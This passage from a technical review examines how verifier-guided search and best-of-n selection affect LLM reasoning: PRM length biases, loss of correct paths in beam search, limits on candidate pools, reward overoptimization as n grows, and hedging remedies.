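Changing only the PRM can nearly double the length of the search's output. Liu and colleagues ran searches with the same generating model and budget but two different PRMs, both built by the RLHFlow project on the same Llama model. Searches using the PRM trained on solutions from a DeepSeek model consistently produced nearly twice as many tokens as searches using the one trained on solutions from a Mistral model.

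The likely cause is the PRMs' training data. The DeepSeek solutions averaged 333 tokens, with 58 per step, and the Mistral solutions averaged 237, with 47 per step. A PRM may give higher scores to solutions that resemble its training examples. The length gap is much smaller in the training data than in the search output, so repeated selection may have amplified the preference, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

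In one example, the Mistral-trained PRM gave high scores to short responses, and the search returned a wrong answer. With the other PRM, the search used more tokens and found the right answer. But using more tokens did not always improve accuracy. Searches with a Qwen PRM used more tokens than those with Skywork-PRM-7B and were about equally accurate.

Whether a search tends towards truncated or padded reasoning depends on both the verifier and the rule for combining its step scores. Taking the product encourages truncation, as does a process reward model (PRM) that overrates short answers. The mean and the geometric mean encourage padding when the added steps score above the average, and using only the last step's score does so when the final step is easy. A verifier that gives wordy steps higher scores encourages padding under any of these rules.

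Opposite biases do not necessarily cancel out. Two steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.90, but merging them into one wordy step that scores 0.97 raises the product to 0.97. A search that multiplies the scores from such a PRM can therefore favour a few long steps over many short ones. The solution it returns may then have an ordinary number of tokens despite leaving out a step.

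## Wider search and the loss of correct reasoning paths

Beam search cannot return to a partial solution it has discarded. If the verifier ranks every promising partial solution too low, the search misses the right answer, no matter how many complete solutions it returns. A wider search keeps more partial solutions, but it also produces more wrong ones that the verifier may score too highly.

### Guided search against independent samples

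In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared step-level beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently. They tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH. The verifiers were a PRM trained on automatically labelled steps and a value model trained on solutions labelled only by their final answer. The value model estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from any partial solution.

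At each step, the search generated eight continuations for each surviving path and kept the best eighth of all the candidates. To return 32 solutions, it kept the best 32 of 256 candidates each time. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution is correct.

With one returned solution on GSM8K, PRM-guided search led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points with either model. It had lost that lead by 16 solutions and was about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the value-model search at only four solutions.

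The table shows how many percentage points guided search was ahead of (+) or behind (−) repeated sampling with DeepSeekMath. MATH sorts its problems into five difficulty levels. For the last two rows, the training data left out all problems of the tested level.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
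| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search fell further behind on harder problems, where developers would most want it to help. Part of this pattern may come from a ceiling on scores, because the gap can't be large on easy problems that 32 samples solve if search solves most of them too. On unfamiliar problems, the gap clearly widened with the value model, but by only 1 to 2 points with the PRM. Yu and colleagues also found missing labels in the PRM's training data, which they suspect made it the weaker of the two verifiers.

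### What coverage leaves out

Coverage favours repeated sampling because it counts a problem as solved if even one sample is correct. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 32 independent samples include at least one correct solution 81% of the time. But a user who needs one answer still has to find a correct one among some 30 wrong ones, and a majority vote may well pick a wrong answer.

Other researchers have criticised the measure, also known as pass@k, for this reason. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a very large number of samples gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct solution by chance. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as the number of samples grows without limit, coverage approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving. At that limit, coverage gives no information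 about how reliably the model solves them.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is only an upper limit on the accuracy of a single returned answer. The two are equal when a program can recognise a correct solution, as in formal theorem proving. For ordinary mathematics questions, a vote or a verifier has to choose the answer, and much of the advantage in coverage can be lost in that choice. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, eight samples had an average coverage of 79.8% across 23 problem sets. Choosing one answer from them gave an accuracy of 72.7% with the best PRM rule and 71.4% with majority voting, while PRM-guided beam search scored about 72%.

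In another respect, the comparison favours search, which generates eight continuations for each path it keeps and so writes roughly eight times as much text per returned solution. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), a follow-up with Mistral 7B on GSM8K, reports coverage of 75.4% for a value-model search that returns one solution, against 52.9% for one sample. Eight samples, which take about as much text as that search, reached 84.7%. For about the same amount of text, repeated sampling therefore had higher coverage even when the search returned only one solution, though the eight samples had not yet been narrowed to one answer.

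### Where the correct paths were lost

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined value-model searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They called a candidate valid if it could still lead to the right answer. They classed a failure as a generation failure if the model produced no valid candidate at some step, and as a selection failure if valid candidates existed but the search kept none of them.

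Selection failures ranged from 77.1% of the total for Mistral on MATH to 88.6% for DeepSeekMath on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the count for PRM-guided search, but they expect a similar split.

These figures probably overstate how many problems a better verifier would have solved. Yu and colleagues had the model complete each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted the candidate as valid if any completion succeeded. With 64 candidates, that makes 1,024 completions per step on MATH. Even if the model solves a problem only once in 500 attempts, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 1,024 independent completions succeeds. Discarding a candidate that passed this test by luck matters little, since the model would probably have failed to finish it correctly anyway. Any selection rule also struggles when valid candidates are rare. If only one of the 64 is valid,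 keeping eight at random loses it seven times out of eight.

Small risks at each step also add up. Joo and Klabjan show that the chance of keeping a viable path to the end is at most the product of the chances of keeping one at each step. For example, if each selection has a 3% chance of discarding the last viable path, a 30-step search loses it about 60% of the time.

Early selections probably carry the greatest risk of discarding a correct reasoning path. Measurements in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* show that PRM scores are least reliable far from the end of a solution, although the paper describes them as less reliable with depth. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-n can use the more reliable late scores, whereas beam search has to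 discard candidates before those scores are available.

### A limit on the number of useful candidates

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on how wide a search should be. They model each candidate's score as its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. One of the n candidates is correct, and its true quality exceeds that of the n − 1 wrong ones by Δ.

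The correct candidate has only one chance of a lucky error, while the wrong ones have n − 1. For large n, the best wrong score exceeds the wrong candidates' true quality by about

σ√(2 log(n − 1))

on average, where log is the natural logarithm. The expected best wrong score catches up with the correct candidate's when this bonus equals Δ. Solving for n gives what Dalal and colleagues call the maximum useful candidate pool:

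n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

In the experiments, a beam of width k extends each of its k paths in k ways, so it chooses among k² candidates. The largest useful width is therefore the square root of n̂, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Maximum useful candidates | Maximum useful beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

The limit rises steeply with the quality of the scorer. Raising that quality from 2.33 to 3, an increase of less than a third, allows more than five times as many candidates. Dalal and colleagues conclude that improving the scorer is a better use of effort than widening the beam.

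The limit is conservative even within this model, because the square-root formula overstates the bonus for small pools. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives 2.33σ, whereas the exact average is about 1.74σ. Dalal and colleagues also point out that a beam can keep the correct path without ranking it first, and that real pools often contain several correct candidates. They therefore describe their limit as a lower bound on the safe width. They also write that search beyond it is expected to do harm, but this follows much less clearly from the model.

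### Perplexity and PRM scoring on MR-BEN

Dalal and colleagues tested their prediction on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects that span mathematics, science, medicine and logic. They ran step-level beam search with widths of 1 to 4 on each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At width 1, the model draws a single sample, so there is nothing to select from.

They compared two scorers, perplexity and a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd step labels. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model, based on its average log-probability per token. With perplexity, each model scored its own reasoning, and lower values counted as better.

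| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

With perplexity, the wider search left Qwen's accuracy flat and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With the PRM, all three models gained between 3.4 and 8.9 points. Mistral made almost all of its gain by width 2, where it scored 50.8%.

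The contrast between the scorers is convincing because it goes in the same direction in all three models. The losses under perplexity are less certain. Llama's score at width 4 has a standard error of 3.4 points and Mistral's 2.7, so chance could account for either drop. But these errors include differences between subjects, so a subject-by-subject comparison might be more precise.

The experiment doesn't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues measured neither Δ nor σ. They infer from the results that the useful width is 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM. Almost any results would fit some value of Δ/σ.

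Mistral's accuracy on high-school biology questions fell from 63.0% at beam width 1 to 59.7% at width 4. In one case, the search returned a wrong answer because its path scored −3.0405, which was 0.009 higher than the −3.0496 of a path with the right answer. In 25 cases where only the single sample was right, the path that beam search chose consistently had the better score. This pattern is weak evidence of a special failure, because a search for high scores should usually find higher ones than a single sample does, whether its answer is right or wrong.

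Dalal and colleagues also observe that the top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of 2,770 selections. This is more useful in practice because developers can check such margins without knowing the right answers. However, a small margin is harmless if both candidates are correct, and whether 0.1 is small depends on how widely the scores vary. They also suggest a trial run comparing widths 1 and 2 on a few problems with known answers, which directly tests whether selection helps.

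### Why independent errors cannot make search worse than chance

In the model that Dalal and colleagues use, picking the highest-scoring candidate is never worse than picking one at random. If all candidates had the same true quality, their scores would differ only by random error, and each would be equally likely to come first, as in a random pick. Raising the scores of the correct candidates by Δ, with the errors unchanged, can only move those candidates up the ranking, so it cannot lower the chance that one of them comes first. This holds for any number of candidates and any amount of error.

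For example, with Δ/σ = 1, the formula gives a limit of only 2.6 candidates. Yet when one of 16 candidates is correct, picking the highest-scoring one finds it about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick.

The predicted decline appears because the model adds only wrong candidates as the pool grows. In a real search, some of the added candidates are correct. If a quarter of all candidates are correct and Δ/σ is still 1, the top-scoring candidate is correct about 55% of the time in a pool of 4 and about 67% of the time in a pool of 16. In that case, widening the search helps even far beyond the supposed limit.

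Joo and Klabjan include this benefit in their analysis. If each continuation has probability p of staying viable, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 5%, that chance falls from 81% with 4 continuations to 44% with 16 and 4% with 64. Widening the search helps only if this gain outweighs the greater risk of selecting an overrated candidate.

They also tested the effect of independent errors directly by adding normally distributed noise to a PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered the accuracy of PRM-guided beam search by 12.7% of its original value, and noise three times as large lowered it by 16.9%. The small further drop would be expected if the smaller noise had already made the choice close to random.

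When a score contains very large errors, stricter selection can lower quality, but not below the average of unselected options. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses selection by a score that is the sum of true quality and an independent error. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, raising the required score raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error, the quality of the selected options eventually returns to the unselected average.

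Performance can therefore really fall below that of single samples only if the errors depend on the candidate. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, give an example from a beam search on MATH. The PRM scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct step at 0.76. They then scored both steps repeatedly while randomly switching off parts of the PRM. The wrong step's score was much less stable, with a variance of 0.032 compared with 0.001 for the correct step.

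Unequal errors like these can make selection worse than chance. Suppose a quarter of the candidates are correct, and correct steps score 0.76 on average and wrong ones 0.60, with the two variances that Song and colleagues measured. The top-scoring candidate would be correct about 54% of the time in a pool of 4, but only 16% in a pool of 16, below the 25% expected from a random pick. This calculation only illustrates the mechanism, because the repeated scores measure how unstable the PRM is, not how wrong it is.

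An experiment by Yu and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They drew candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always keeping the highest-scoring ones. At their highest temperature setting, 10, a candidate scored 1 was only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one scored 0, so the scores had little effect on the choice. This method still retained a valid path more often than strict ranking did, by 6.1% on MATH and 11.2% on each set of unfamiliar problems.

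Strict ranking could not have done worse in this comparison if the value model's errors had been independent and equally spread. One likely reason is a lack of variety, since the top eight candidates may all share the same mistake. Yu and colleagues tested this only on individual selections, so it is unclear how many more problems a complete search would solve this way.

Length may also cause linked errors in perplexity scores. Dalal and colleagues averaged log-probability over the question as well as the reasoning. Suppose a question of 100 tokens has an average log-probability of −2 per token, and every token of the reasoning has −0.3. The overall average is then −1.15 after 100 tokens of reasoning and −0.73 after 300. The longer trace scores better because it dilutes the question's low average, even though its reasoning is no more predictable. Dalal and colleagues do not report the length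 of their traces, so this explanation for the losses of Llama and Mistral remains untested.

### PRM-guided search beyond width 4

Dalal and colleagues did not run PRM-guided search beyond width 4, because a single subject with one random seed already took about a week on one GPU. They therefore did not observe the decline their theory predicts at larger widths.

Joo and Klabjan tested wider searches, using a PRM-guided beam search that kept 4 of 16 candidates in one setting and 16 of 64 in another. The larger search was more accurate in all eight combinations of two models and four problem sets. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, for example, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.6%, while best-of-n rose from 75.2% to 76.8%. At the larger budget, beam search beat best-of-n on all four problem sets with the other model, Phi-3.5-mini, and was level or slightly behind with Qwen. If this PRM starts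 to reduce accuracy at some width, that width is probably above 16 for these problems.

The closest result to the predicted decline comes from generating more candidates without keeping more paths. When Yu and colleagues kept eight paths and generated more candidates per step, coverage stopped improving and in some cases fell. In their follow-up, coverage on GSM8K fell markedly as the pool grew from 32 to 256 candidates with 16 paths kept. But this is again a fall in coverage. Keeping 16 of 256 candidates is much stricter than keeping 16 of 32, so the surviving solutions may be more alike. That alone would lower coverage, even if no individual solution were worse.

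The follow-up also tested a remedy. Yu and colleagues trained a value model that produces a range of plausible scores for each candidate, usually a wider one for candidates unlike its training data. To fill each place in the beam, the search draws one plausible score per candidate and keeps the candidate with the highest draw. A promising but unfamiliar opening can therefore survive even if its average score is low. The coverage figures for Mistral 7B on GSM8K were:

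| Solutions returned | Repeated sampling | Ordinary value-model search | Search with uncertain scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

The new search did worse than the ordinary one when it kept only one path, because a random draw sometimes rejected the best candidate. With 8 or 16 paths, the benefit of added variety outweighed this loss. Yu and colleagues found that allowing for uncertainty helped little on MATH, where the value model was much less accurate. The method can also discard a correct path if the value model confidently gives it a low score.

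## Best-of-n: how selection shifts length and eventually quality

Best-of-n picks from complete traces that the model samples normally, so it changes only how often each one is returned. This selection can make the returned traces longer or shorter on average, and with a large n it can also make them worse.

### How far selection can move the output

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it is under ordinary sampling. If a trace turns up once in a million samples, best-of-64 can return it only when it is among the 64 drawn, and the chance of that is at most 64 in a million. Exact search has no such limit, which is why it could return empty translations that sampling almost never produced.

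The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under best-of-n to its probability under ordinary sampling, averaged over the outputs that best-of-n returns. A value of zero means no change, and the unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural.

A formula for this divergence follows from the ranks of the scores. Let u be the share of ordinary samples that score below a given output. Without ties, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single sample, while the best of n samples has the density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, so the divergence is:

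log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the formula as exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves it is an upper bound. For example, if a model has only two possible outputs, each equally likely, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. For long reasoning traces, which almost never repeat word for word, the bound should be close to the true value unless many scores are tied.

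### How selection changes length

If a scorer tends to give longer traces higher scores, picking the top score also tends to pick a longer trace. The size of this effect is easy to calculate if score and length are jointly normally distributed. A trace whose score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected length of

average length + ρ × σ × z

where ρ is the correlation between score and length and σ is the standard deviation of length. Best-of-n picks the highest of n values of z. If mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the average change in length is:

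ρ × σ × mₙ

The following values are an illustration, with an invented correlation of 0.3 and an invented standard deviation of 300 tokens.

| n | Divergence bound (nats) | Expected maximum, mₙ | Average change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | +93 tokens |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | +159 tokens |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | +211 tokens |

A negative correlation shortens the returned trace by the same amounts. Going from 1 to 4 samples changes the length more than going from 4 to 16.

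The divergence also limits the shift. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that a policy with a divergence of K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations. The same bound applies to length if length is normally distributed. With n = 64, average length can increase by at most 756 tokens, and a score that depended only on length would add 703.

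To check whether a correlation of 0.3 is realistic, we can use *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which measured the correlation for five reward models that each give one score to a whole response. The paper compared 64 responses to the same question, as best-of-64 does. The last two columns apply the formula to its correlations, again with an invented standard deviation of 300 tokens.

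| Reward model | Correlation, GSM8K | Correlation, AlpacaEval | Implied change, GSM8K | Implied change, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.297 | +0.168 | +209 | +118 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | +0.030 | −0.061 | +21 | −43 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.022 | +0.134 | +15 | +94 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | −0.005 | +0.065 | −4 | +46 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −0.024 | +0.088 | −17 | +62 |

AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended instructions. Only DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, comes close to 0.3, and only on GSM8K. The predicted effect on school mathematics is almost zero for the newer models.

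Correlations that pool responses to different questions can be misleading, because some questions call for longer answers than others and best-of-n only compares answers to the same question. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation was 0.316, but within single questions it was about 0.10. An earlier correction reduced the pooled correlation to 0.037 but left the within-question correlation at 0.116, slightly worse than before.

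Fein and colleagues instead correct the reward model itself. They find the direction in its activations that separates longer responses from shorter ones and remove that component before the model computes a score. On GSM8K, this reduced DeBERTa's correlation from 0.297 to −0.005 and raised its best-of-64 accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%. Accuracy with the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. Those models all scored between 65% and 72%, far above even the corrected DeBERTa, so length bias explains only a small part of DeBERTa's poor choices.

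They also tested what happens when a correct answer gets longer without getting better. For each GSM8K question, they compared a wrong answer with a concise correct answer and with a wordier version of that correct answer. The concise versions averaged 171 words and the wordy ones 477. DeBERTa could not distinguish the concise correct answer from the wrong one, but it usually scored the wordy correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models were less likely to score the correct answer above the wrong one when the correct answer was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. These results don't contradict the positive correlations on AlpacaEval, where a longer answer may contain more content.

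The relation between length and score may not be linear either. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. Scores rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. If that holds for reasoning traces, a formula that assumes a constant slope would overstate the effect among traces of several thousand tokens.

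Zhao and colleagues then trained a reward model to be independent of this predicted score. Under best-of-8, responses from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 148 tokens with the uncorrected reward model and 125 with the corrected one. For Gemma2-9B, the averages were 179 and 123. GPT-4, acting as judge, also preferred the responses chosen by the corrected reward models more often, with and without an adjustment for length. At least in these tests, the extra length did not make responses better, but the responses were short replies to general instructions, not reasoning traces.

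### Why quality can rise and then fall

A scorer can rank most outputs correctly and still fail under heavy selection. Suppose wrong answers fill the bottom half of a scorer's ranking and also its top 2%, and all the answers in between are correct. A single sample is right 48% of the time. Best-of-n is right if the highest-ranked sample falls in the middle band, which has a probability of 0.98ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ. This is 86% for n = 4 and peaks at 87% for n = 5. It then falls to 72% for n = 16 and 27% for n = 64, because 64 samples usually include at least one of the overrated wrong answers.

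Tracking such a decline with human judges would take an enormous number of ratings. Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the judges. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its preferences between pairs of responses, and used the proxies for best-of-n. The large model's score, which they treat as the true reward, first rose with n and then fell. It followed this formula:

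true reward = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here α describes how much selection helps at first, and β how strongly it hurts later. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the divergence. Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the reward declines slowly as n increases. If the peak were at n = 19, or 2 nats, the gain would not disappear until n reached about 8,100, or 8 nats. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

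Larger proxies and more preference data both improved the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger response-writing model gained less from selection, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain this decline, just as they could not make step-level search worse than chance. Gao and colleagues also show that such errors would only make the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy's score.

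Aouad and colleagues studied how the amount of preference data limits the gain from selection. In their theoretical model, the gain grows no faster than the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million therefore raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

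They recommend letting the divergence grow in step with log M. For best-of-n, this means n can grow at most roughly in proportion to M, the number of comparisons. Their proof that the gain is achievable covers only n up to roughly the square root of M, so the safe range may be much smaller.

### Best-of-n on reasoning problems

In those experiments, one reward model judged another on general instructions. Reasoning problems allow a stricter test because a program can check the final answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and chose among them with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

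In one example, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect response first out of 1,000. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond. The response explains every step, but it calculates Raymond's amount by halving David's 100 pounds instead of Sarah's 400, so it gives the difference between Raymond and David as 50 pounds instead of 100. For another question, the reward model ranked a short, correct solution 976th.

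An accuracy of 1.7% is so low that mistaken reasoning may not be the only cause. The prompt in these examples requires a special marker before the final answer, and the laundry response has no marker. If the reward model gave higher scores to long responses that did not follow the required format, some of the lost accuracy could come from answers that the grading program could not extract.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Fixing the Broken Compass* that the effect of a reward model depends on how hard the question is. With 32 responses sampled for each MATH-500 problem, best-of-n did worse than majority voting on easy problems and better on hard ones. This makes sense because most samples on an easy problem agree on the right answer, so a scorer can only add mistakes. On a hard problem, the right answer may be in the minority, and majority voting would miss it. Monte Carlo tree search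 showed the same pattern when its final choice relied on the reward model.

As n grew, the selected answer also changed from right to wrong more often, and this happened more under best-of-n than under voting. These changes need not lower overall accuracy, because other answers change from wrong to right. Li, Cao and colleagues think reward models struggle with rare responses unlike their training data. Their evidence is that the highest-scoring wrong answer to a question had usually appeared fewer than five times among the samples. But wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so a wrong response picked at random would often have a rare answer too.

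The results for temperature are more convincing. As sampling became more random, best-of-n got steadily worse, while majority voting and coverage stayed about the same until the temperature passed 0.9. The samples still included correct answers about as often, so best-of-n got worse because the reward model chose poorly among them. Tree search also did best with moderate variety, for example with five branches at each point rather than more.

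Their remedy, CRISP, starts with weighted best-of-n on normalised scores. It then uses the opening steps of high-scoring responses to start the next round of sampling, and stops early if the responses agree on a few answers. With a process reward model, it solved 76% of MATH problems with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 61% for ordinary best-of-n with the same scorer. Its samples are less independent than those in ordinary best-of-n because later ones share their openings.

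### Hedged and pessimistic selection

The simplest way to avoid the decline is to stop at the right n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true quality can change as n grows: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's method, HedgeTune, needs a one-time calibration set of responses with both proxy scores and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and calculates the n at which true quality stops improving. In the example with the overrated top 2%, that is n = 5.

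The four curves cover every case only if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Khalaf and colleagues claim too much when they state that no other curve is possible for any bounded measure of quality. For example, suppose an answer is correct if its proxy score ranks in the bottom half, or above 90% of samples but below the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n is then right 60% of the time with one sample, 39% with three, 95% with 50 and 37% with 1,000. A developer who finds that three samples do worse than one therefore can't conclude that 50 would do worse still.

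They also use soft best-of-n, which picks each sample with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ at zero, every sample is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In the tulip example, λ = 10 returns the overrated trace D 47% of the time, instead of always, and one of the two correct traces 46% of the time. Another variant, best-of-Poisson, randomly varies the number of samples between runs. In theory, it comes within 0.007 nats of the smallest divergence that could achieve the same average proxy score.

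In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy perfect except among its top 5% of responses, where they reversed its ranking. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Tuning also avoided the decline that occurred with some small trained proxies. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy, because hedging can limit the harm from a bad scorer but can't make its scores informative. A single setting for all questions may also work poorly if, as Li, Cao and colleagues found, selection hurts on easy questions and helps on hard ones.

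Yu, Wu and Block leave n alone and lower the scores of unusual responses. They train a small network to predict some of the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. A large prediction error marks a response as unfamiliar, and the selection rule becomes:

adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error

They trained this network only on responses to GSM8K questions. The table compares accuracy at n = 512 with the reward model's accuracy at its best n.

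| Problem set | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 | Reward and penalty, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined score nearly removed the decline. On the other two sets, picking the most familiar-looking response using the penalty alone beat any use of the reward model. This result is due more to the reward model's poor performance on those problems than to the penalty. The penalty moved the laundry response from first place to 996th and the short correct solution from 976th to first. Since typical responses follow the required format, part of the penalty's benefit may again come from format. The penalty could also reject a correct solution that uses an unusual method.

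### The same problem in translation

Human judges have checked the results of selection in translation. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) sampled 128 translations of each sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, then selected among them with learned quality metrics. Best-of-n used a metric that scores a translation against its source, and minimum Bayes risk decoding used one that measures how closely the samples resemble one another.

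Selecting translations with a metric greatly improved their score on that metric. With MetricX, which estimates errors, the average fell from 1.58 for greedy decoding to 0.66. But in professional-style error ratings of 400 passages in each of six language pairs, selection with a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding, and in four cases it was significantly worse.

The selected translations were often more fluent but less accurate. For Chinese user reviews, selection with MetricX cut the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36. In one case, a seller says that an item has not been shipped yet, but two metrics gave a better score to a fluent translation in which the item is out of stock.

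Other learned metrics also rated these translations above the greedy ones, so checking against them did not reveal the problem. The experiments by Gao, Khalaf, Aouad and their colleagues may have a similar weakness, because they used a reward model's scores as the true scores. If that model shares some of the proxy's biases, quality could start to decline earlier than the curves suggest.

Kovacs and colleagues combined several metrics by ranking the 128 samples on each and picking the sample with the best average rank. Human raters found the best combination significantly better than greedy decoding. A translation that exploits one metric's weakness usually ranks lower on the others, so it rarely wins. Only one person rated each translation, but the same person rated all versions of a passage, which makes the comparison between methods fairer.

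### Best-of-n compared with step-level search

Best-of-n usually distorts reasoning less than step-level search because it selects only once. Choosing the best of four continuations at each of ten steps takes about as much text as sampling four complete traces. A single best-of-4 choice has a divergence of at most 0.64 nats, but the divergences of ten choices add up, to at most 6.4 nats. Best-of-n would need about 1,600 complete traces to reach the same bound.

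The effect on length also accumulates. If step lengths are independent and step scores have the same correlation of 0.3 with step length, choosing among four candidate steps ten times lengthens the trace by an average of 293 tokens, compared with 93 for best-of-4.

Strong selection is useful if the verifier is reliable. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* notes that applying best-of-n to successive blocks of text generally achieves a similar balance of reward and divergence with an n ten times smaller. Step-level search can therefore apply strong selection with little compute.

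On MATH, Li, Cao and colleagues found that the ranking of methods differed between models. With Llama-3.1-8B, best-of-n with a process reward model solved 62% of the problems, majority voting 57% and beam search 56%. With Qwen2.5-3B, beam search solved 73%, majority voting 64% and best-of-n 61%. Best-of-n is most useful when correct answers are present but in the minority, the scorer can recognise them, and n is small enough that the samples rarely include answers the scorer badly misjudges.

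## Choosing the shortest of several reasoning chains

With reasoning models, the shortest of several sampled traces is often more likely to be right than a random one. Choosing it needs no verifier, and it saves computation because the program can stop the longer traces before they finish. However, a preference for short output made wide-beam translation much worse, and in the tulip example it picks trace A, which skips a step.

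### Stopping when the first traces finish

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, call their method short-m@k. It works as follows:

1. Start k traces on the same question in parallel.
2. As soon as m of them have finished reasoning, stop all the others.
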